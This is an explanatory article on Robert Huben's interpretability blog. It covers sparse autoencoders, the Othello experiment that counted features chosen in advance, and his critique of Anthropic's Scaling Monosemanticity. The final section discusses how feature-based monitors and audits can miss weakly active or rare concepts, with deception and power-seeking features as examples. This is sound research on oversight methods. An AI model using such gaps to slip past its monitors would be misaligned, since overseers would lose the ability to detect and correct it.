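# From AI to ZI: Robert Huben's blog on interpretability research and AI safety

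## The blog, its author, and how a sparse autoencoder is trained

*From AI to ZI* is Robert Huben's Substack blog about AI safety and the inner workings of neural networks, started in November 2022. In 2023, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, Huben joined the small team behind one of the papers that brought sparse autoencoders to language models, and the blog's technical posts centre on that method. The posts include research reports, notes on other people's papers, short arguments about AI risk, and a set of forecasts for 2023 that Huben graded that December. In one purely mathematical post, Huben explains a "magic trick" from a popular tweet and uses it to discuss functional analysis. In the research posts, Huben keeps returning to the question of how to tell whether a method for reading a neural network has found what matters in it.

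Huben also posts as Robert_AIZI on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a good deal of AI safety research first appears. Most pieces are on both sites, with the LessWrong copy linking back to the Substack. A few are only on LessWrong, including the mathematical explainer, a comparison of the team's method with Anthropic's, and Huben's latest known post, *SAEs You Can See: Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Clustering*. As of November 2025, the Substack had nothing newer than 3 June 2024.

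### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "gave" can take in information from the earlier word "Alice". The feedforward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer vector are the neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score,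 called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. The list of numbers at any of these points is called an activation.

In *How Does GPT-3 Spend Its 175B Parameters?*, Huben counted the parameters in each part of this architecture. If the residual stream has width y, attention in each layer needs four matrices of about y by y, or 4y² parameters. The feedforward layer is four times as wide in the middle, so it needs two matrices of y by 4y, or 8y² parameters. Almost everything else is negligible at GPT-3's full size, so the feedforward layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. The count came within about 1% of OpenAI's published figures for all but one of the GPT-3 models. Huben concluded that analysing transformers without feedforward layers, which researchers did at the time because the mathematics is cleaner, leaves out much of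 the model.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a feedforward layer one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore learn little about what the model is computing from seeing that this neuron is active. There is even less reason to expect each number in the residual stream to have a single meaning.

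One suspected cause is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each property of its input its own direction, called a feature, and have more features than dimensions. This causes interference, because activating one feature also registers slightly on its neighbours, but the interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. For example, a passage is rarely in both Korean and Arabic, so the features for those languages can overlap and seldom interfere.

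Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building a model without superposition, but concluded that this would not work for language models. They give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors a neuron that mixes features, so researchers have to extract the features from the model afterwards.

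Huben's *Explaining "Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders"* (2023) treats this as a problem in linear algebra. The feature directions are the columns of a matrix F, and an activation x equals Fc, where c lists how much of each feature is present. In Huben's example, 2 units of "royal", 0.5 of "male" and 3 of "young" might represent "prince". Reading the model means recovering c from x. When there are more features than dimensions, this is impossible in general because many different lists c produce the same x. It can become possible if c has only a few nonzero entries, all of them positive. If only one feature is active at a time, recovery works as long as no two features lie on the same line, and even a plane has room for any number of such directions. Huben conjectures that real models have features like this.

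### Encode, cut off, decode

Nobody knows F in advance for a real model. The sparse autoencoder is a way to estimate it from activations alone: a small network with one hidden layer, usually wider than its input, whose only job is to output a copy of what went in. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the paper Huben co-wrote, used this form:

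c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a candidate feature direction of length one. Encoding takes the dot product of x with each row, which measures how far x points in that row's direction. It then adds a bias b, which has one learned number per feature and works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Decoding adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its coefficient in c. The weights are called "tied" because encoding and decoding use the same matrix, transposed for decoding.

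Training runs through millions of activations and adjusts M and b to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients times a constant α, which the researcher chooses. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The rows of M must keep length one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the rows longer and the coefficients smaller. The procedure uses no labels.

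A small example in two dimensions shows what each step does. It has three features 120 degrees apart, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2) and f₃ = (−½, −√3/2), with tied weights and no bias. The input is (2, 0), which is two units of f₁. Its dot products with the features are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and decoding gives 2f₁ = (2, 0), an exact copy of the input from one feature. Without ReLU, the two negative values would stay in the sum and the output would be (3, 0).

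If f₁ and f₂ are both active at one unit each, the input is (½, √3/2). Its dot product with f₁ is only ½, because f₂ points partly away from f₁ and cancels half of it. The reading for f₂ is also ½, and the reading for f₃ is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The output is ½f₁ + ½f₂, which has the right direction but half the length. If all three features are active at one unit each, they cancel to (0, 0), and none of them can be recovered. A bias doesn't solve the problem, because adding ½ to every reading corrects the output for the pair but turns an input of (2, 0) into (2.5, 0). Three features can therefore share two dimensions only if they are rarely active together.

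The sparsity term can make training understate how strongly a feature is present, even when training finds the right direction. For a single feature of true strength 2 and α = 1, the loss at coefficient c is (2 − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = 1.5.

Artificial data lets researchers check whether the procedure recovers the true features or just some set that gives a low training loss. For the interim report that Huben was explaining, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge generated about 15 million points from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. For each true direction, they found the closest learned one, measured the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and the autoencoder came close over a good range of settings. It did much less well on a real language model of 31 million parameters, where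 there was no list of true features to score against. One method estimated that the model had 100,000 features, while another did not allow a confident estimate. Huben also disagreed with part of the report's interpretation of its data. The researchers expected that a dictionary (the learned set of features) would blend features together if it was too small. Huben thought the plots fitted better with a small dictionary learning real features, starting with the most common.

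### The 2023 paper

Cunningham, Ewart and Logan Riggs share first authorship of the paper, and Huben and Sharkey are the other authors. The 2024 conference version lists Huben first, so later work such as *SplInterp* (2025) cites it as Huben et al. The team mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. A training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

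To score thousands of features, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. The procedure gives GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature is strongly active, and GPT-4 writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activation, token by token, on five more such fragments and five random ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score. The paper prints the first five features of one dictionary, without selection. Among these, "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description, legal terms scored 0.19, and "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

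On average, though, the learned features beat every baseline in the early layers. The baselines were the model's own coordinates, random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which the data vary most) and independent component analysis (which finds directions whose distribution of readings is far from a bell curve). The lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the learned features hardly improved on the alternatives, so the headline result is mostly about early layers. The authors suggest that late features may be better explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure doesn't measure, and they may be right.

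The team found more vivid evidence by examining single features by hand. One feature is active almost only on apostrophes, and when the team removed it from the residual stream, the logit for "s", the token that follows in "let's" and in possessives, fell the most. Two other features cover the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The effect on the output is a real check because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output. However, the team was looking for an apostrophe feature when it ran a sentence with apostrophes and noted which features were most active, so this example shows that clean features exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

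The indirect-object test asks whether the features are the right handles for changing behaviour. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and should continue with "Bob". The team also ran a version with "Vanessa" in place of Bob and saved its feature coefficients. They then reran the Bob sentence and, at one layer, moved some of the features to their Vanessa values:

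x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here c̄ⱼ is the saved coefficient and the sum runs over the chosen features. An existing search algorithm ranked the features by how much each one helped. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, bringing the model's predictions equally close to the Vanessa predictions took fewer and smaller changes with sparse features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty (α = 0) showed no such advantage, so the penalty was responsible for it.

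When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40, so the dictionary was missing a good deal of what the model uses. α also had no natural setting, because sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy as α varied, with no sharp bend to mark a correct number of active features.

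### Anthropic's recipe beside it

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, a few weeks after the paper, and Huben wrote a point-by-point comparison of the two methods. Both teams used one hidden layer, ReLU and the same two kinds of loss, but most of their other choices differed.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual stream | MLP |
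| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A custom model with one layer |
| Width of the activations | 512 and 1,024 | 512 |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied weights | Untied weights |
| Bias | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training data for the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Dead features | Left alone | Resampled during training |

Some of these differences follow from the first row. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights because they expected the same direction to detect and define a feature, and because tying halves the memory needed. Tying did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP activations, where the team also found dead features, which never activate and so get no further training. In MLP dictionaries with two features per neuron, sometimes fewer than half of the features fired often enough to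 be scored. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices left fewer features dead. So the two groups' experiences with MLPs were more similar than they appear in the table.

Untied weights give the encoder some freedom to correct for interference. In the 120-degree example, the encoder could detect f₁ with the direction (1, 1/√3), which is orthogonal to f₂. It would then correctly read f₁ as 1 in the pair f₁ + f₂, but would read it as 0 in the pair f₁ + f₃, so this direction helps only if f₁ occurs with f₂ more often than with f₃.

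Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead features and reset their encoder weights to match data points that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They also found that more training data made the features subjectively sharper. They used 800 times as much data as the smaller project, so it is hard to blame any weakness of that project on its architecture alone.

Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the team trained a second language model from a different random start and ran the method again, they found a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's.

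Two teams, using separate code and studying different parts of different models, both found features that people could understand and that changed the output in the expected way. A bug or a quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, and Bricken and colleagues cite others' multilayer work as a reason to think their one-layer result generalises. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because both teams built on the same interim report, studied language models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and judged success in much the same ways, by inspection, automated descriptions and editing single features.

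All of those checks start from a feature the autoencoder has already found, so none of them can reveal a feature it missed. Bricken and colleagues write that they searched for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) still describes the lack of a ground truth for a language model's concepts as a basic obstacle. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, defend the method as a tool for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if it is less effective for acting on known ones. Missed features matter a great deal for that use, and counting them requires a model whose features someone can list beforehand, as Huben did in 2024 with a network trained on the board game Othello.

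## Testing whether a sparse autoencoder finds features chosen in advance: the Othello experiment

In March 2024 Huben and his co-authors on the 2023 paper reported a test of autoencoders. They listed features they knew a model contained, then counted how many an autoencoder recovered without labels. Huben calls these "called-shot" features, as in pool, where a player names the pocket before shooting. A high count would be some evidence that autoencoders also find the features that matter in language models. A low count would reveal a limitation and give researchers a test case for improving the method.

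### Why Othello suits the test

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour, so one disc can change colour many times in a game.

Othello-GPT, introduced by Kenneth Li and colleagues, is a small transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data contain no boards. Li and colleagues could still read the position of the discs from its activations with a nonlinear classifier, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later did so with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained with labels to read a known property. The labels are easy to produce here, because a program can replay the moves and record what is on each square. When Nanda and colleagues edited activations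 along the probes' directions, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which suggests that the model uses this information.

Linear probes work well only with the right categories. When Li and colleagues used them to classify squares as empty, black or white, the probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda found that "empty", "own" and "enemy" worked much better, where "own" means the discs of the player about to move. Dean Hazineh and colleagues reduced the error to 0.5% with these relative categories. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a model on a smaller 6 by 6 board and found that a probe was 98.0% accurate with the relative categories and 75.5% accurate with the absolute ones (empty, black and white).

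The reason is that the model predicts moves for both players, and both follow the same rule of trapping the other side's discs, so a disc's color matters only in relation to whose turn it is. To get from "own" to "black", a classifier would have to reverse its answer every time the turn changes, which a single fixed direction can't do.

### The procedure

Huben trained a new Othello-GPT with 25 million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream of width 512. Training made two passes over 640,000 random games, and the resulting model had an error rate of 5% in predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues' model, trained on 20 million games, has an error rate of 0.01%.

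Huben then trained one probe for each of the 64 squares on the residual stream after layer 6, using 100,000 labelled games. The training left out the first few and last few turns, where probes do worse. The probes were wrong about 10% of the time, an error rate much higher than Hazineh's but well below chance.

Each probe gives three scores, a, b and c, one per class. Only the differences between them affect the probe's answer, so a high value of a means little if b and c are higher still. Huben therefore scored each class with

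a − 0.5(b + c)

which doesn't change when all three scores shift together. If the scores are 5, 1 and 3, the first class gets 5 − 2 = 3. Adding 10 to each score gives 15 − 12, which is again 3. With three classes on 64 squares, this makes 192 directions in activation space.

Huben compared probes with autoencoder features using AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The measure needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", which is convenient because an autoencoder feature only has a strength. Huben counted a classifier as good if it scored above 0.9, a threshold he called "semi-arbitrary". Of the 192 probe directions, 180 passed. The other 12 belong to the four central squares, which have discs on them from the start.

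The autoencoder had the same form as in the 2023 paper, with tied weights and 1,024 features, twice the width of the residual stream. Huben trained it on layer 6 with another 100,000 games, four times over. Outside a narrow range of the sparsity coefficient α, training collapsed and the autoencoder either had no active features or explained none of the variance. At the chosen value of 0.077, about 12% of the features (about 122) were active at a time, 17% of the variance was unexplained, and almost no features were dead. A dictionary that split the board exactly as the probes do would need 64 active features, one per square, so enough features were active to represent the board this way. Huben then checked every feature against every class on every square.

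### Nine features, all for empty squares

Nine of the 180 had a matching feature with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine detect whether a square is empty. The best feature for telling whose disc is on a square reached 0.86, on a corner square. The best for a non-corner square reached 0.83.

These cases are easy because a square is empty if no one has played there, and a corner disc can't be trapped, so it never changes colour. The autoencoder found no good classifier for anything that depends on discs being flipped, and flipping is most of what makes the board hard to track.

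Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The runs again found the same kinds of feature, mostly for the ring of squares around the centre and for the corners, so the misses were not due to one unlucky run. The corners were the only squares where any run produced an own-or-enemy classifier above 0.9. Huben suggested that the inner squares stand out because players can use them from the start and because they affect which other moves are legal, but did not test this.

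Some features also seemed to detect legal moves, which the model was trained to predict, but their scores were misleading. Every legal move is onto an empty square, so a feature that detects emptiness gets a good score for legality even if it doesn't detect trapped discs. Suppose that a square is occupied in half of all positions, empty and legal in a quarter, and empty but illegal in a quarter. A perfect detector of emptiness would then have an AUROC of 0.83 for legality, because it ranks the legal positions above the occupied ones and level with the empty, illegal ones. Huben noticed the problem when he plotted the activations and saw that, for some features, the distributions for legal moves and for empty squares were nearly identical.

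The autoencoder also learned interpretable features that were not on the list. One is strongly active when squares F2 to F6 all have white discs, and weakly active when the neighbouring squares E2 to E6 all do. Huben found it by looking at features that scored badly as classifiers but whose activations fell into two clear groups. He did not examine most of the 1,024 features this way, because people are slow at spotting patterns in Othello boards. The nine therefore measure only how much of the chosen list the autoencoder recovered, and give little indication of how many features are interpretable.

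### The correction to 33

In an edit dated 7 March, Huben raised the count to 33 of 180, after readers suggested using earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Most of the gain came from changing the layer. Layers 2 and 3 worked best, and an autoencoder on layer 3 found up to 30 good classifiers. Nearly all of the 30 were for squares in the ring around the centre or on the edge of the board, with only one in the ring between. Using separate weights brought a further small improvement, mainly in layers 2 to 4, but did not fill that gap.

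Huben had counted the 180 with probes on layer 6, so the corrected fraction compares an autoencoder on one layer with probes on another. It also uses the best of the several layers tried. Even so, the autoencoder missed more than four fifths of the list.

### Objections and replies

One reader objected that researchers don't get to choose a model's concepts. A probe shows that the model contains information about a square, but the model may not represent each square as a unit, and in that case an autoencoder without a feature for each square is correct. Huben agreed with the premise and replied that this made the result interesting. A model might have one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't, and an autoencoder might find many readable features while missing the first set. The same could happen in a far more capable system that people need to check. Huben offered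 Othello-GPT as one example that this is possible, and softened the report's bolded statements, which some had read as claiming more.

The objection is stronger at layer 6 than at layer 3. Another researcher, who had run causal experiments across the layers, reported that the model mostly uses its board features in the middle layers, although probes keep getting more accurate with depth. Late in the network, the model mainly needs information about which moves are legal. Testing at layer 6 therefore favored the probes over the autoencoder, so 33 is the fairer number.

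A more specific objection is that the sparsity penalty favours features for combinations of squares. Suppose two facts about the board have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length one. If both facts hold, two separate features need coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2α. A single feature pointing along u + v, scaled to length one, gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. The autoencoder needs further features for boards where only one of the facts holds, but its average penalty is still lower if the two usually occur together. In Othello they often do, because each move turns whole lines to one colour. The feature for a run of white discs is what we would expect from this argument.

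The argument also implies that several features together should classify a square well even if none does so alone. Huben called this a plausible failure mode that someone should test.

Others thought that both networks needed more training. Huben had stopped training the language model early, when its error was on track to reach 0.01% with a few orders of magnitude more data. A team working with Nanda had already trained autoencoders with various widths and sparsity penalties on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' accurate model, and told Huben that the results were extremely similar. So the weak language model is probably not the cause, but the autoencoder is harder to rule out. One reader pointed out that longer training had improved it a good deal and suggested using 10 to 100 times more data. Huben had also not measured how well the language model performs when the autoencoder's reconstructions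 replace its real activations, so nobody could tell how much information the autoencoder had lost.

A researcher who knew Huben then used the same code to try other ways of enforcing sparsity on layer 3. The ordinary penalty gave 29 good classifiers, close to Huben's 33, and using no penalty gave only 1, so the penalty clearly matters. The best alternative, which keeps the 70 largest coefficients and shrinks the rest to below 0.5, gave 45, a quarter of the 180. The comparison somewhat favors the new methods, because the researcher chose their settings partly by this same count.

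### Later tests on board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested combinations the same year in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). They trained over 500 autoencoders on Li and colleagues' Othello model and as many on a chess model, all using activations from after the sixth layer. They scored the autoencoders in two ways, both using F1. An F1 score is high only if the property usually holds when the feature is active (precision) and the feature is active in most cases where the property holds (recall).

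To compute coverage, the team found the single feature with the best F1 for each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these scores over all properties. This is similar to Huben's count. Board reconstruction measures how well features work in combination. The team used 1,000 games to identify features that indicated the contents of some square with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they filled in the board from whichever of those features were active and scored the result.

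| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

One would expect the gap between 0.52 and 0.95 if the autoencoder had learned combinations of squares. A feature for five white discs in a row is right about all five squares whenever it is active, but it is inactive on most boards where only one of them is white. It therefore helps to rebuild the board but classifies any one square poorly. Most of the board was therefore present in the dictionary, but not as the features Huben had listed. The metrics also leave out empty squares, so none of Huben's original nine would have counted.

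The autoencoder's coverage score of 0.52 may be too low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the evaluation code leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so an autoencoder's coverage of Othello cannot exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, the corrected value is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so it must have been calculated differently, and the real difference between the two is probably smaller than the table suggests.

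Cao and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs on layer 5 of the same Othello model, choosing versions with roughly equal numbers of active features. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so a poor result with one design is weak evidence about the others, although the teams had also trained them differently.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) loosely supports the move away from layer 6. Du and colleagues used the same architecture as Huben and trained autoencoders on every layer with ten seeds. In layer 1, the best features were mostly for corners and edges, and in layers 2 and 4 squares near the centre became prominent too. They also looked for features for "stable" discs, which can't change colour for the rest of the game, and found most of them in layers 2 to 4. The details varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues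 acknowledge that a stable-disc feature may actually respond to a mixture of corner and edge patterns.

They conclude that autoencoders give more insight than probes, but their evidence is thin. They accepted features with an AUROC above 0.7, well below Huben's threshold, and did not count the squares that the autoencoders missed. Their maps for the two methods also show different quantities. One counts the squares that the best features classify, and the other counts neurons whose weights resemble a probe.

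Zhang addressed the worry about undertraining more directly. Each autoencoder was trained to reduce the model's prediction error instead of to copy activations. The 6 by 6 model picks legal moves with 99.62% accuracy, and with an autoencoder in place, accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point of that. Zhang then used decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions drawn from about 700 facts about the game, to try to predict when each feature would be active. The trees predicted 35.8% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly (an F1 above 0.99), but only 6.8% in layer 5.

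Many of the clearest early features follow the rule that a certain square has not yet appeared in the list of moves. Discs never leave the board, so this means the square is empty. A much better autoencoder on a much better model therefore also has its cleanest features for empty squares, where Huben found nine. However, the low figure for late layers is partly due to the list of facts, which could not adequately describe 13 to 20% of features. The figure also measures how many of the features found can be explained, whereas Huben measured how many of the expected features were found.

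### Known and unknown concepts

The position paper by Peng and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a way to reconcile results like these. It separates tasks where the concept is an input from the researcher, such as "does this text mention dogs?" or "make the chatbot less sycophantic", from tasks where the concept is the method's output, such as "what makes people click on a headline?" An output concept may be an ordinary idea such as surprise, but it counts as unknown because nobody could have named it beforehand as the answer.

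The well-known failures are all on the input side. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers on 113 tasks, and those built on autoencoder features did no better than those built on raw activations. In a benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an autoencoder, and both prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better. The successes that Peng and colleagues cite are on the output side, such as finding concepts that predict engagement with headlines, or tracing what a language model represents while it does addition. They add that results with known concepts have been improving too, so the distinction is not strict.

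They argue that detection failed because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts a classifier trained on it at a disadvantage. That is a good argument when labels are available, but without labels, the form of the information matters too. Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves in Othello games by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. They compared the shifts just before and just after the suspect move with those in legal games. The AUROC was 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 in the feature space of the best of their eight autoencoders, although the autoencoder can't have added any information. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.94 on its own test games, so it is still the better choice when labels are available.

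Huben's experiment belongs partly to each side. The experimenter knew the concepts, but the autoencoder's training made no use of them, so the test imitates a search for unknown concepts and then checks the result against the known ones. It is therefore evidence about the use that Peng and colleagues recommend, and it suggests that such a search may miss many concepts. Someone who had never heard of Othello and inspected the features one by one would have learned that some squares were empty and that white sometimes had five in a row, but would have missed most of the board. The reconstruction score of 0.95 would not have helped, because Karvonen and colleagues needed the true boards to work out what each feature stood for.

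How much this matters depends on what the autoencoder is used for. A social scientist looking for hypotheses about headlines needs only a few good ones, and can check them against new data. An auditor checking whether a model represents something dangerous needs to know what the search would have missed, because the model may represent a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

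## Judging what a feature means: Claude 3 Sonnet's features and clusters of points

A feature that is in the dictionary can also mislead an auditor if its label fits only a few of its activations. Huben raised this problem in June 2024 in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, his notes on a study Anthropic had published two weeks earlier. In that study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

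The design had hardly changed since 2023, but the dictionaries' width surprised Huben. Anthropic doesn't publish Sonnet's dimensions, but he estimated that even the smallest dictionary had at least 30 features per dimension of the residual stream. His own team had mostly used 2, and Anthropic's earlier study mainly 8.

### A feature and its strongest examples

The study's best-known feature activates strongly almost only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. To check that the feature represents the bridge, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well that description fitted the text at about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The description fitted well at all the strong activations, and less well as the activations got weaker.

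Huben looked at how often the feature activates at each strength. He read Anthropic's chart as showing that the label fits only very strong activations, which are less than 10% of the total, and that the median activation is on text that Claude rated irrelevant to the bridge. He compared using the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

This is easy to miss because Anthropic's feature pages take samples from equal intervals of activation strength between zero and the maximum. The lowest fifth of that range supplies only a fifth of the sampled intervals, even if it contains 92% of a feature's activations. Huben asked Anthropic to print each interval's share of the activations beside its examples.

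Weak activations hardly matter for steering, because the researcher sets the feature far above its normal range. Huben wrote that if someone found a feature for "aligned with human flourishing", they could turn it up to ten times its maximum and the method would be good enough. A monitor, however, has to work with the values that occur naturally. Suppose a "code error" feature is active on 1,000 tokens, of which 80 are in faulty code. An alarm that goes off at any activation would give 920 false alarms. A higher threshold would remove most of them but would also miss every error on which the feature is only weakly active.

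We can't estimate how many errors that would be from Anthropic's ratings. They measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active, but a monitor's misses depend on how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this was harder to measure. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. Huben suggested a larger but very simple test, searching a body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence.

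Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations. These activations may reflect low confidence or a related idea, such as another San Francisco landmark, though interference or a flaw in the autoencoder could also cause them. Rounding small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. The largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

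One of Huben's co-authors on the 2023 paper made a similar point in the comments and proposed weighting activations by their strength. If 8 activations of strength 10 are about the bridge and 92 of strength 0.5 are not, the bridge accounts for 8% of the activations but 63% of their total strength (80 of 126). But the co-author also pointed out that removing weak activations makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, so the model makes some use of them. Deception, for instance, might show up as several other features being weakly active together. Huben's answer was to hide activations below about half of a feature's maximum and count the tokens that still have an active feature. If few do, the well-labelled part of the dictionary describes little of the text.

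### Seven of 22 safety features reappear

Huben's other complaint was that the study did not address how likely the autoencoder is to find a feature, given that the feature is important. That was the question behind the Othello experiment, where the first autoencoder found only 9 of 180 features named in advance and later versions found 33. Anthropic instead measured how likely a concept is to be present, given that its feature is active.

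As a rough check, Huben took the 22 safety-relevant features that the study's supplementary lists gave for the 1M autoencoder and looked for counterparts among those listed for the 34M one. He found counterparts for seven. "Villainous plots to take over the world" matched "expressions of desire to seize power", and biological weapons were on both lists. Enriching uranium for a nuclear weapon, spying on someone, phishing and betrayal had no match, although the 34M autoencoder was more than 30 times as large. He concluded that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features, so whether it finds a crucial one may depend on the random seed.

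A reader objected that nobody had said the lists were complete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full 34M dictionary would find at least some of the missing 15. Huben found this plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features, since the neatly matched pairs did not look like the result of random checking. According to the study's credits, which partly answer his question, the team searched with sets of prompts and trained classifiers, and looked for related features among the nearest directions in the dictionary. This kind of search can find matched pairs without finding every feature that belongs on a list.

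The body of the study also supports the reader. The 34M dictionary has a feature for scam emails and another for "treacherous turns". Their matches with phishing and betrayal are about as close as some that Huben accepted, and counting both would make the tally 9 of 22. Some of the others may have split into narrower features, as "San Francisco" did, with one feature in the 1M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. For both reasons, the tally is weak evidence.

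Templeton and colleagues report better evidence for Huben's conclusion in their section on completeness, where they ran something close to a called-shot test. They gave Sonnet a prompt naming a concept, took the five most active features, had Sonnet describe each one, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

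Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how common it is. The chance that it has one passes 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. About 65% of the 34M dictionary was dead, leaving 12 million live features, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding everything, and that doing so with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

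This is a problem for an auditor, because a dangerous concept may be rare in ordinary text. The model may still express the concept through a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The researcher can also change the training data, though this helps only with dangers that someone has already thought of. Huben's co-author, who had trained an autoencoder only on chess and got only chess features, recommended using many texts that contain whatever one hopes to find.

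### A correlation of 0.3

In his notes, Huben also disputes how separate the features are from the model's neurons. For 82% of the 1M features that Anthropic sampled, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which Templeton and colleagues took to mean that no neuron matched strongly. But 0.3 seemed enormous to Huben compared with what chance would produce. Over 100,000 tokens, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.003. The largest of 240,000 such correlations (his guess at the number of neurons) should be about 0.016, and none in his simulation reached 0.02.

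Both readings are partly right, because a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature. Unrelated random numbers are also a poor comparison, because neurons and features respond to the same text. The co-author's explanation was that some neurons have a single meaning, so some features should match them. He also expected strong matches with "outlier dimensions", a few coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large values, but Anthropic reported no strong correlation with any residual stream coordinate.

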